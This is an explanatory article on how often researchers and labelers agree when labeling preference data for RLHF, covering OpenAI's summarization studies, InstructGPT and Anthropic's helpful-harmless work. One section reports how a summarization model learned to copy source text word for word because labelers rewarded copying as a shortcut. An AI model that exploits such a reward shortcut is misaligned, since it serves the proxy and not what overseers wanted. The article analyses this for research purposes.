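# How often researchers agree with each other when labeling preference data for RLHF

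## What does an agreement rate between two researchers measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior instead of a hand-written scoring rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to work from 2011 in which programs inferred their goal from people's preferences between behaviors. The method is useful for language tasks such as summarization, because nobody has a formula for a good summary but almost anyone can read two summaries and pick the one they prefer.

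Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the procedure as the AI company OpenAI used it to teach a language model to summarize posts from the website Reddit. People first make comparisons. A comparison is one labeling item: a prompt (here, a Reddit post) with two or more model outputs (here, summaries), from which a person picks the best. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict those picks. It gives each output *y* for a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the picks as well as possible:

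$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_0) - r(x,y_1)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, so two outputs with equal scores get 50 percent each. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model until it writes outputs with high scores.

People's choices between outputs are the reward model's only evidence of which outputs are good. Stiennon and colleagues usually sent each comparison to only one person, so if two people would have answered it differently, the reward model was trained on the answer of whichever one happened to receive it.

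Most of the people who make comparisons are labelers, whom a research team hires as contractors or crowdworkers. The OpenAI team released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Its researchers could not make that many themselves, so they recruited labelers from the freelancing platform Upwork and two labeling firms, Scale and Lionbridge.

The researchers labeled some items anyway, for practical reasons. Before hiring at scale, they did many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a small first group of labelers, and drafted the instructions from that experience. New labelers then worked through a shared training set, where some items immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers later labeled more items from time to time to check how often each labeler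 agreed with them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which Scale ran the quality control, but the authors still supplied about 100 example comparisons and a few "gold-standard" labels. A gold-standard label, or reference label, is a researcher's choice that serves as the right answer for testing labelers.

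When researchers and labelers answer the same comparisons, their answers give three agreement rates, which are easy to confuse. Labeler-researcher agreement is the share of comparisons on which a labeler and a researcher pick the same output. It helps show whether the labeler understood the job as the research team meant it. Labeler-labeler agreement is the same share for two labelers. It helps show how consistent the workforce is, but it can be high even when every labeler has a habit that the researchers would object to. Researcher-researcher agreement is the share for two researchers, and it is a test of the reference labels. If two researchers disagree on a quarter of the items, a labeler who misses the reference label on one of those items may have agreed with the other researcher.

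Two researchers could agree on every label and still be wrong. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement statistics, compares this to two witnesses of the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the percentage of choices that match. If two researchers label 100 comparisons and pick the same output on 73, their raw agreement is 73 percent. But people who choose at random also match some of the time, and they match more often when there are fewer options. On average, two people choosing at random match on half of two-way comparisons and a quarter of four-way comparisons. Artstein and Poesio conclude that raw percentages from different studies are not comparable until they are adjusted for chance.

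Chance-corrected agreement does this. With raw agreement *A* and *K* options, it is

$$\frac{A - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

The numerator of the fraction is the pair's agreement above chance, and the denominator is the highest possible agreement above chance. A pair scores 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by choosing randomly, and below 0 if they agree less often than that.

The correction makes a large difference to the two best-known figures on this subject. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 61 percent of summary comparisons in the 2019 study and on 73 percent in the 2020 study. In 2019, however, they were picking the best of four summaries, and in 2020 the better of two:

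$$\frac{0.61 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.48 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{0.50} = 0.46$$

The twelve-point gap is gone. Anyone who reads the raw figures as a year's improvement in how consistently researchers label is mostly looking at a change in the number of options. (The correction does not make the tasks equally hard, of course. Finding the best of four texts takes more reading and more trade-offs than choosing between two.)

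Cohen's kappa has the same form as the formula above, but it replaces the fixed 1/*K* with a chance level estimated from how often each person chose each option. If one researcher picks the first of two outputs with frequency *p* and the other researcher picks it with frequency *q*, the agreement expected by chance is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This adjustment matters a great deal when one category dominates. Artstein and Poesio give the example of a labeling task in which 95 percent of utterances are statements and 5 percent are requests. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would match on 90.5 percent of items, so a raw agreement of 90 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

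Preference comparisons mostly avoid this problem. "First output" and "second output" refer only to positions on a screen, so if the software shuffles the order, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their final evaluations, each person's picks should split about evenly between them. When *p* = ½, the expected agreement in the expression above is ½ whatever *q* is, so kappa and the simple fixed-baseline formula give the same answer. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, 2024) states that kappa, a related coefficient called Scott's pi, and the fixed-baseline formula (which statisticians call S) all coincide when the two options come up equally often.

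The fixed baseline also has a weakness, because it counts options that nobody uses. If two researchers agree on 75 percent of two-way comparisons, the corrected figure is 0.50. Adding two answer options that neither ever chooses raises *K* to 4 and the corrected figure to 0.67, although none of their choices has changed. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that any chance level rests on an assumption about how people would answer by chance alone and is never observed in the data. They advise publishing the raw agreement alongside any corrected figure. That seems right, and for preference labels it takes almost no effort, since a reader who has the raw rate and the number of options can redo the correction in a few seconds.

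### What happens to ties

Many labeling forms let a person mark a comparison as a tie if they have no preference. Research teams can count ties in at least three ways, and the choice can change the agreement rate more than how the labelers answer.

Here is an invented example. Two researchers label ten comparisons between an output A and an output B:

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
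|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | A | B | A | A | B | tie | B | tie | A | B |
| Researcher 2 | A | B | A | tie | B | tie | A | B | A | tie |

The two researchers name the same winner on five comparisons (1, 2, 3, 5 and 9) and both call comparison 6 a tie. On comparisons 4, 8 and 10, only one of them names a winner. They pick opposite winners only on comparison 7.

If a tie counts as a third answer, the two researchers match on 6 of 10 comparisons. If the team drops every comparison that either researcher called a tie, the two match on 5 of the remaining 6. A half-credit rule gives one point for a matching answer, half a point when exactly one researcher calls a tie, and nothing for opposite picks, for a total of 7.5 points out of 10.

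| Treatment of ties | Count | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third answer | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Comparisons with a tie drop out | 5 of 6 | 83% | 0.67 |
| Half credit when one person ties | 7.5 of 10 | 75% | 0.44 |

The last column corrects for a chance level of 1/3 with three answers, 1/2 with two, and 5/9 with half credit. The half-credit level is 5/9 because two people who spread their answers evenly over A, B and tie would match on a third of the items and earn half a point on another four-ninths. After correction, the half-credit and three-answer figures are nearly equal. The figure without ties stays far above both because dropping ties removes the comparisons that at least one person found too close to call.

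An agreement rate that counts only comparisons where both people have a preference is legitimate, but it measures only how often those preferences match. Stiennon and colleagues computed their rates this way. Comparing such a rate with one that includes the hard cases is misleading.

A benchmark from 2025 shows how far apart the two can lie. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, built a test for AI models that judge explanations of why an image is real or AI-generated. Each item has an image and two competing explanations, and the possible answers are "First", "Second", "Tie" and "Both Bad". To see how well their written criteria worked, they had two people label the same 100 items. The pair gave the same answer on 68.0 percent of them. Where both people named a winner, they agreed 98.3 percent of the time. (Yang and colleagues describe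 the two only as annotators, so neither number counts as a researcher-researcher rate.)

With 100 items, a rate of 98.3 percent must mean that the two people both picked a winner on 58 to 60 items and disagreed on one of them. On the other 40 to 42 items, at least one person answered "Tie" or "Both Bad", and their answers matched only about a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that people have different thresholds for poor quality, so when two explanations are weak, one person rejects both and another finds one slightly better. The two people almost never preferred opposite explanations, but they often disagreed about whether either one was better.

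The comparison with AI judges here also depends on how ties are treated. Yang and colleagues compare the 98.3 percent with 88.76 percent for the best AI judge and see a visible gap between models and people. With all four answers counted, the best AI judge matched the human label on 68.92 percent of the benchmark, about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. The 98.3 and 88.76 percent figures also exclude different items. The human figure excludes an item if either person declined to name a winner, but the AI figure excludes it only if the human label was not a winner, so an AI judge that answers "Tie" when the human label names a winner is marked wrong. The gap may well be real, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

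### What a report has to state

Medicine has a checklist for reporting agreement rates, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies. The version in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* includes items on who the raters were, how many took part, and how the researchers chose the sample size. An agreement rate for preference labels needs much the same documentation, plus a few details specific to the task.

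An agreement rate depends first on the number of options, which sets the chance level, and then on how ties are treated, which made a difference of thirty points in the image benchmark. It also depends on where the pairs come from, because two outputs from one model often differ very little, while a model's output and a human-written one tend to differ enough to make choosing easier. In OpenAI's 2020 study, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest kind of pair to about 80 percent on the easiest.

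The precision of an agreement rate also depends on the number of items. The standard error of a rate *A* over *n* independent comparisons is √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*), so a rate of 73 percent on 100 comparisons has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Distinguishing a true rate of 70 percent from one of 75 percent, with a difference of two standard errors, takes roughly 640 comparisons for each rate. In the image benchmark, one more opposite pick would have lowered the rate from 98.3 percent to below 97 percent. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) recommends publishing a confidence interval with every agreement figure and describing the annotators' background and training.

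Ten thousand comparisons labeled by the same two researchers would measure precisely how often those two agree, but would show little about a third. Five researchers make ten pairs, which is enough to notice if one researcher reads the instructions differently from everyone else. Artstein and Poesio also favor more than two coders, because two people can easily share a misreading, and their agreement then looks like reliability.

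A report also has to state whether the researchers had discussed the items. Artstein and Poesio want coders to work independently, and they are wary of using long-term collaborators, who may agree because they know the purpose of the research rather than because the written instructions are clear. Two researchers who wrote an RLHF paper together fit that description fairly well. If they have also discussed the comparisons, their rate no longer measures how often two people agree when they judge independently. For example, OpenAI's researchers reached about 95 percent agreement on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

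## What did OpenAI find in 2019 and 2020 when its researchers labeled the same items?

In both of its early summarization studies, OpenAI measured how often its researchers agreed with each other. The 2019 paper has eight authors, and six of them also wrote the 2020 paper, which has nine. Neither paper names the researchers who did the labeling, but some of them may have labeled for both studies.

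### Two authors and 100 comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on four tasks and later checked the quality of the labels for two of them. In the sentiment task, people read a short excerpt from a book and picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. In the summarization task, they read a Reddit post and picked the best of four summaries.

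The labelers had a few lines of written instructions, which described a good Reddit summary as useful, accurate on the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as including information that was not in the post. The instructions did not rank these qualities, so labelers had to decide for themselves between an accurate summary that missed the point and a slightly wrong one that captured it. Ziegler and colleagues admit that honest people, including themselves, struggled to make such trade-offs consistently.

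OpenAI's researchers first asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10. Two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the model's outputs changed during training. Asking labelers to pick the best output worked better because it avoids both problems.

To control quality, Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers, collected items on which several of them agreed, and mixed those items into the freelancers' ordinary work. Freelancers who did badly on those items lost the job. Scale only sometimes checked against reference labels from the researchers, so a habit the trusted labelers shared could have gone undetected.

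Five percent of the comparisons went to five different labelers each. After data collection, the researchers sampled 100 of these comparisons, and two authors labeled each one. All the outputs in this sample came from the model as it was before it learned from human choices. The results, with the researchers' error margins, were:

| Who is compared | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |
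| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

The margins of error on the researchers' agreement rates are consistent with one standard error for 100 independent comparisons per task. With a sample that small, the true rate at which researchers agree with each other on either task could easily be in the low fifties or the low seventies, in percent.

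Two researchers agreed with each other more often than a researcher and a labeler did, by 18 percentage points on sentiment and 23 on summaries. Those gaps are too large to blame on the sample size. After correction for chance, agreement between researchers was 0.49 on sentiment and 0.48 on summaries, compared with 0.25 and 0.17 between labelers and researchers. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers' labels carried real information but were not as good as labels the researchers made by hand.

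The researchers themselves agreed only about 60 percent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a clear right answer, especially when outputs are similar. There was also no tie option, so two researchers who both thought the same two of the four summaries were tied for best still had to pick one, and they matched only by chance.

In the bottom rows of the table, labelers agreed with researchers more often than with each other on sentiment (44 percent against 38), but less often on summaries (38 percent against 46). If labelers judged as the researchers did but less carefully, they would agree with researchers more often on both tasks, because only one person in the pair would be careless. The summary rates suggest instead that the labelers shared a way of judging summaries that the researchers did not. The difference on summaries is only about one and a half standard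 errors, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but the trained model's behavior also supports this explanation.

### Two versions of the labeler-researcher rate

Ziegler and colleagues write in the main text of their paper that they agreed with Scale's labelers 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on Reddit summaries. Their appendix contradicts this, giving those figures as the rates of agreement between two labelers. It puts agreement between labelers and researchers at 44 percent on sentiment and 38 percent on summaries.

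The appendix is more likely to be correct. Researchers labeled only 100 comparisons per task, so a rate that involves a researcher should be less precise than a rate between labelers, which can be calculated from every comparison that five labelers answered. The 38 and 46 percent figures have margins of 2 points, and the 44 and 38 percent figures have margins of 5, as expected if the appendix's row names are correct. Someone probably copied the wrong row into the main text.

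Kaufmann and colleagues repeat the main text's error in their survey of RLHF, reporting that researchers agreed with labelers "only 38% or 46%" of the time. In both the main text and the appendix, researchers agreed with each other far more than with labelers. But the main text's figures suggest that labelers agreed with the researchers more on summaries than on sentiment, while the appendix shows the opposite. Readers also can't tell from the main text's figures that the summarization labelers agreed with each other more than with the researchers.

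### How the labelers came to reward copying

After training on 60,000 labels, the summarization model copied about 71 percent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries word for word from the post, and about 98 percent of those in its news summaries word for word from the article.

Ziegler and colleagues had three labelers choose between the model's summary and a human-written one for each of 1,024 texts per dataset. The majority preferred the model's summary on 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. But labelers preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the trained model's summary on 55 percent of posts and 60 percent of articles.

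The researchers had not wanted a model that just copied text. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post about the study, they write that they disagreed with the labelers about the human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. Labelers were instructed to penalize made-up information, but the instructions did not mention copying. GPT-2 often made things up. When the researchers checked 30 of its original summaries from each dataset, only 6 were accurate in each. Sentences the model copied were usually true, so labelers chose them and the reward model learned to score copying highly. After training, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate.

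OpenAI's researchers guess that labelers preferred copied summaries to accurate human-written ones because they wanted to work fast and had found a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it." Labelers can check whether a sentence appears in the post in a few seconds, but they have to read the whole post to judge whether a paraphrase is faithful.

The shortcut was hard to catch because the project sent the model's outputs to labelers during training and typically got answers back in about 30 minutes. By the time Scale noticed someone's poor work, the reward model might already have learned from it. The researchers often labeled outputs themselves to see how a model was doing, but they were uneasy about publishing judgments of their own models and published only the accuracy counts.

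The 100 comparisons that the two authors labeled come from an earlier stage, when the model copied only about 4 percent of the sentences in its Reddit summaries from the post, so labelers had few copied sentences to reward. Ziegler and colleagues give no agreement rate for the later outputs.

Some of the human-written summaries were bad, so lazy labelers can't be blamed for all of the disagreement. One of the sample posts in the 2019 paper is a long, heartfelt tribute to a musician, and its human-written summary reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". A labeler could reasonably prefer three sentences copied from the post. For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues dropped posts with very short human-written summaries because they had found that these were usually poor.

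Stiennon and colleagues also looked again at the news articles, where labelers still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary. This time the researchers read through the labelers' judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, a labeler had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of the human-written summaries in those 20 cases, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. These summaries were the news sites' "highlights", often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable. So, at least for news, the labelers had better reasons for preferring copied text than the 2019 account suggests.

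On Reddit posts, the new labelers gave poor marks to summaries that only copied the post. Stiennon and colleagues also tested a rule that always picks the summary with more copied text, using pairs of summaries from one model. The rule's choices matched the labelers' choices 58 percent of the time and the researchers' 62 percent, so there is no sign that these labelers favored copying more than the researchers did.

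### What OpenAI changed for the 2020 study

In its post about the second study, OpenAI says it changed its approach because labelers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the trained models reflected those ratings. The company hired about 80 contractors and took over most of the work of training and checking them.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
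| Outputs per comparison | Four | Two |
| Ties | Not possible | Possible, but excluded from agreement rates |
| Timing | Answers within about 30 minutes, during training | Large batches between rounds of training |
| Who checked the labelers | Scale | OpenAI's researchers |
| Whom labelers had to match | Mainly Scale's trusted labelers | The researchers |
| Criteria for a good summary | A few unranked lines | Six qualities in rough order of importance |

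The list of six qualities began with whether the summary captured the essence of the post, then clarity and accuracy, and ended with style. The instructions still said there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and that labelers would learn how to do this from practice and feedback.

Stiennon and colleagues describe their quality process as having four steps, but they number the steps from 0 to 4, which makes five. The process began with the researchers' own trial labeling and the training of new labelers.

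In the main labeling work that followed, a labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. Stiennon and colleagues call these notes "naive interpretations" and found that they exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might miss. Writing them also forces a labeler to work out what a summary means before checking it against the post, which makes the copying shortcut less tempting. The labeler then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

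Items from a shared pool made up 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's work. The team used them to measure how often labelers agreed and to give feedback, since it could show people where they had disagreed. Labelers could also ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The team paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing.

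In the last step, the researchers also used their periodic check on each labeler to find a confidence level above which that person's labels should match the researchers' 80 percent of the time on average. They used only labels above that level when choosing between reward models.

The team also watched for drift, a gradual change in what labelers reward. Most batches included some comparisons between a human-written summary and one from the same kind of model each time. A change in labelers' preference between the two would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the preference stayed roughly constant across batches. In 2019, the researchers had often discovered a drop in label quality only after a training run ended.

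All this was expensive. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of hours of labelers' time and a significant amount of their own.

### The 2020 agreement rates

Stiennon and colleagues based their main agreement figures only on which summary each person preferred, ignoring confidence and excluding ties. They used only pairs of summaries from a single model, because researchers had labeled more of these pairs than any other kind. The model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained to imitate human-written summaries, but not on people's choices between summaries.

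On these pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4 percent of the time, where the margins are one standard error. If the comparisons were independent, these margins imply about 400 comparisons for the labeler-researcher rate and about 120 for the researcher-researcher rate. The 73 percent figure, which is the best-known estimate of how often RLHF researchers agree, would then come from a sample not much bigger than the one in 2019.

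In the introduction to the same paper, Stiennon and colleagues write that labeler-researcher agreement was "nearly as high" as researcher-researcher agreement. They cite the appendix for this, but its main figures show labeler-researcher agreement four points higher. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so "about the same" would have been safer.

Between 2019 and 2020, agreement between labelers and researchers on Reddit summaries, corrected for chance, rose from 0.17 to 0.54, while agreement among researchers hardly changed. The new hiring and training of labelers probably explain much of the increase, but OpenAI also changed the number of options, the treatment of ties, the selection of posts and the model, and it did not test these changes separately.

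The paper contains several other agreement rates, and the numbers 73 and 77 keep turning up with different meanings:

| Comparisons in the 2020 study | Two researchers | A labeler and a researcher | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model | 73 ± 4% | 77 ± 2% | 69 ± 2% |
| Reward model's training data | not given | 73 ± 3% | 72% |
| Main evaluations of the finished models | not given | 73 ± 3% | 73 ± 2% |

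Stiennon and colleagues estimated the 73 percent for the training data by averaging the labelers' rates of agreement with researchers, giving more weight to people who had labeled more. This figure is a better measure of how closely the labels used to train the reward model matched the researchers' judgment, because the 77 percent covers only one kind of pair. The main evaluations are those in which people compared the finished models' summaries with human-written ones.

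Combining labelers' answers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72 percent for a single labeler to 77 percent for the majority label of three, on training comparisons that enough people had answered. For pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the majority label of three or more labelers matched a researcher's choice 84 ± 3 percent of the time.

Using the majority label corrects a mistake that only one labeler makes, but not a habit that most of them share. The 2019 evaluations also used the majority of three labelers, and those majorities chose the copying model's summaries over human-written ones almost every time.

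OpenAI usually collected only one label per item, because paying three people to label the same item meant labeling fewer items. It also found that removing the labels from the labelers who agreed least with the others did not improve the reward model, and that labels given with low confidence were still worth including.

### Hard pairs and easy pairs

Stiennon and colleagues give approximate researcher-researcher rates for the hardest and the easiest kind of pair:

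| Comparison | Researcher-researcher agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two varied summaries from one model trained by reinforcement learning | About 65% | 0.30 |
| A varied summary from a model trained only to imitate people, against a human-written one | About 80% | 0.60 |

"Varied" here means that the model wrote at a high temperature, which makes its word choices more random. In the harder comparison, both summaries come from a model already trained on human preferences, so they tend to have similar strengths.

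Labelers also agreed less often on pairs from a model trained with human feedback. Two labelers agreed 60 ± 6 percent of the time on those pairs, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance. They agreed 71 ± 3 percent of the time on pairs from a model of the same size, 6.7 billion parameters, trained only by imitation.

The average agreement rate therefore depends on the mix of pairs. In the paper's reward model training data, about a third of the pairs compared a human-written summary with one from a model trained by imitation, and about 13 percent compared two summaries from the same model trained with reinforcement learning. A project that collected more of the second kind would report lower agreement even with the same labelers.

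Stiennon and colleagues also give a range for labelers, from about 65 percent for the least proficient on the hardest pairs to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest. This range is easy to mistake for the researchers' 65 to 80 percent, which reflects differences between comparisons but not between people.

One comparison in the paper shows what a hard choice looks like. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears that she will break down in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble getting her bridal party together. The first summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party, but it wrongly describes her as doubting whether to try on dresses at all. The second is entirely accurate, but it mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four labelers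 chose the first summary and three chose the second. Of the 21 possible pairs among those seven people, only 9 agree. (The researchers picked this example from ten comparisons that had split the labelers, so it is harder than most.)

Researchers agreed 95 percent of the time after discussion, but Stiennon and colleagues do not say how many comparisons they discussed or how they chose them. If they mostly discussed examples for training new labelers, for instance, they may have favored cases with an answer they could explain.

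## Did InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpful-harmless study measure agreement among researchers?

Neither paper states an agreement rate that its own team measured between two researchers, although later work often cites both on how well people agree in RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained to carry out users' requests. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Their figures belong to these pairs of people:

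| Figure | Who is compared | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 72.6 ± 1.5% | Two labelers who produced training data | InstructGPT |
| 77.3 ± 1.3% | Two labelers who produced none | InstructGPT |
| 75% | A job candidate and the researchers (a hiring cutoff, not a measured rate) | InstructGPT |
| 73 ± 4% | Two researchers | OpenAI's 2020 summarization study, quoted in the InstructGPT paper |
| About 63% | An Anthropic researcher and a crowdworker | Anthropic's study |

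### What OpenAI measured for InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale to compare model outputs. Most of the prompts came from customers using a test interface. These customers wanted stories, answers, ideas and rewrites, and only about 4 percent of the prompts were requests for summaries. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine outputs. The team then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine outputs gave 36 comparisons.

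The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors to see whether people who had no part in training would like the model too. These held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair and left out ties, as it did in 2020, the two rates corrected for chance are 0.45 and 0.55.

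The margins on these rates may be too narrow. If 1.5 points is one standard error, it corresponds to about 900 independent comparisons. Just 25 rankings of nine outputs contain 900 pairs, but those pairs are far from independent, because a labeler who misunderstands a prompt will get many of its 36 pairs wrong together. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on all the pairs shuffled into one dataset, it overfitted, and they attributed this to the strong correlation between pairs from the same ranking.

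After the two labeler-labeler rates, the paper quotes the 73 percent from the 2020 study "for comparison". The researchers in that study labeled pairs of Reddit summaries, not the same kind of item as InstructGPT's labelers, so the figure doesn't show that those labelers had become as consistent as researchers. The paper gives no way to tell whether two OpenAI researchers would agree on the better of two short stories more or less than 73 percent of the time. The discussion section later rounds the labelers' own rate to "about 73%", so the same number describes two different pairs of people and a reader could easily confuse them.

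The missing rate of agreement among researchers matters more for InstructGPT than for most projects, because Ouyang and colleagues write that they are partly aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They wrote the labeling instructions and answered the labelers' questions about edge cases. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical paper about what labelers' choices are for, uses InstructGPT as a leading example of what it calls the extension model, in which labelers are supposed to reproduce the judgments the designers would have made. Under that model, a design team can treat disagreement as noise only if the designers mostly want the same thing. Measuring how often the researchers agreed with each other on customers' prompts would have tested that assumption.

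### The 75 percent cutoff

OpenAI did collect researchers' labels for InstructGPT, but it used them to choose labelers. Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared their answers with their own.
- They ranked several outputs for each of a set of customers' prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
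- They wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7.
- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The soft cutoffs were 75 percent agreement on each of the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third. The last part had no right answers, so the researchers made the final selection by judgment, using anonymized results.

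The 75 percent is therefore not a labeler-researcher agreement rate. Some of the people OpenAI hired may have scored 90 percent and others 72, and OpenAI gives no average in its account of the screening. It also mentions only "researcher labels", without specifying whether two researchers ever ranked the same outputs. If they did, OpenAI already had the data to calculate how often researchers agreed with each other on InstructGPT's own prompts.

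### Why the unscreened labelers agreed more

The held-out labelers took no screening test, yet they agreed with each other almost five percentage points more often than the labelers who had passed it. The gap is a bit over two standard errors, so it may not be due to chance, but the comparison can't show that screening failed.

Half of OpenAI's screening test measured candidates' agreement with researchers, and the other half measured how they handled sensitive material. The test did not select people for agreeing with each other. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively spot offensive content in a broad range of areas, and people chosen partly because they notice different things might well disagree with each other more.

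The two groups may also have labeled different items. The held-out labelers made no training data, so their agreement rate presumably comes from evaluations of the finished models. The screened labelers worked on both training comparisons and evaluations, and Ouyang and colleagues do not say which of these the group's rate covers. Most training comparisons were between outputs of models trained only by imitation, and those outputs tend to be similar. The evaluations included outputs from plain GPT-3, which were often much worse. In direct comparisons between the largest models, labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. Two labelers who each chose at random, picking InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, would agree on 74.5 percent of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). A larger share of pairs with one clearly better output could easily produce a five-point gap.

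The instructions also differed. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when they were producing training data. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first and gave them a rule for trading these off against helpfulness. Clearer rules usually make any group of labelers more consistent.

A fair test of the screening would give both groups the same items and compare each group's answers with the researchers'. OpenAI tested for differences only among its own labelers. It divided them into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of labelers in the group left out 69.6 percent of the time. InstructGPT's labelers therefore seem to have judged in broadly the same way, but the experiment didn't test whether the researchers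 did too.

### Anthropic's 63 percent

Anthropic's crowdworkers talked with the model. At each turn, a crowdworker wrote a message, saw two possible replies, and chose one to continue the conversation. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as red teaming, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply.

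Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, because they wanted to test training techniques, not define those terms. They did not filter crowdworkers on agreement. They guessed that people who write well and have interesting conversations also judge replies well, so they reviewed the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80 percent of the data and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with more checking.

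Bai and colleagues compared the crowdworkers' choices with their own only in retrospect, on about 320 examples from their test set. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time on average, which the paper calls poor. The standard error is 2.7 points if the examples are independent. Corrected for chance, the agreement is 0.26, close to the 0.25 between OpenAI's researchers and labelers on sentiment in 2019 and less than half the 0.54 between them on pairs of summaries from one model in 2020. That is about what one would expect, because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2020, did not try to teach people to judge as its researchers did.

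Bai and colleagues call their labeler-researcher agreement rate poor compared with the rates in the 2020 summarization study and InstructGPT. The comparison is fair for the summarization study, which also reports labeler-researcher agreement, but not for InstructGPT, whose measured rates are for agreement between labelers.

The rate is also low for a dataset that excludes many close calls. Crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and Anthropic dropped every comparison with the weakest preference, so the dataset has no ties. The crowdworker therefore had a clear preference on each of the 320 examples, but a researcher could still have been close to indifferent.

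Some features of the task probably lowered agreement. The crowdworkers had written the messages and knew what they wanted, while a researcher had to infer it from the text. Anthropic did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and Bai and colleagues report that the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing broken web links. A researcher who tried the link would choose the other reply. Agreement may also have differed between helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons, which the average would not show, since people may find it easier or harder to agree on which reply is more harmful than on which is more helpful. Just under a third of the comparisons in the dataset behind the test set came from red teaming, so a sample with the same mix would include about 100 of them.

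*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* places Anthropic's study, unlike InstructGPT, under what it calls the evidence model. In this model, labelers contribute their own knowledge of what is helpful or harmful, and a team should choose them for that knowledge instead of their resemblance to the designers. If that is how Anthropic saw its crowdworkers, 63 percent agreement with researchers is not obviously bad, because the researchers could be the ones who are wrong. Calling the rate "poor" makes more sense if the researchers' choices are the standard, but Anthropic's paper doesn't quite settle whether they are.

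### The reward model and the odd sample

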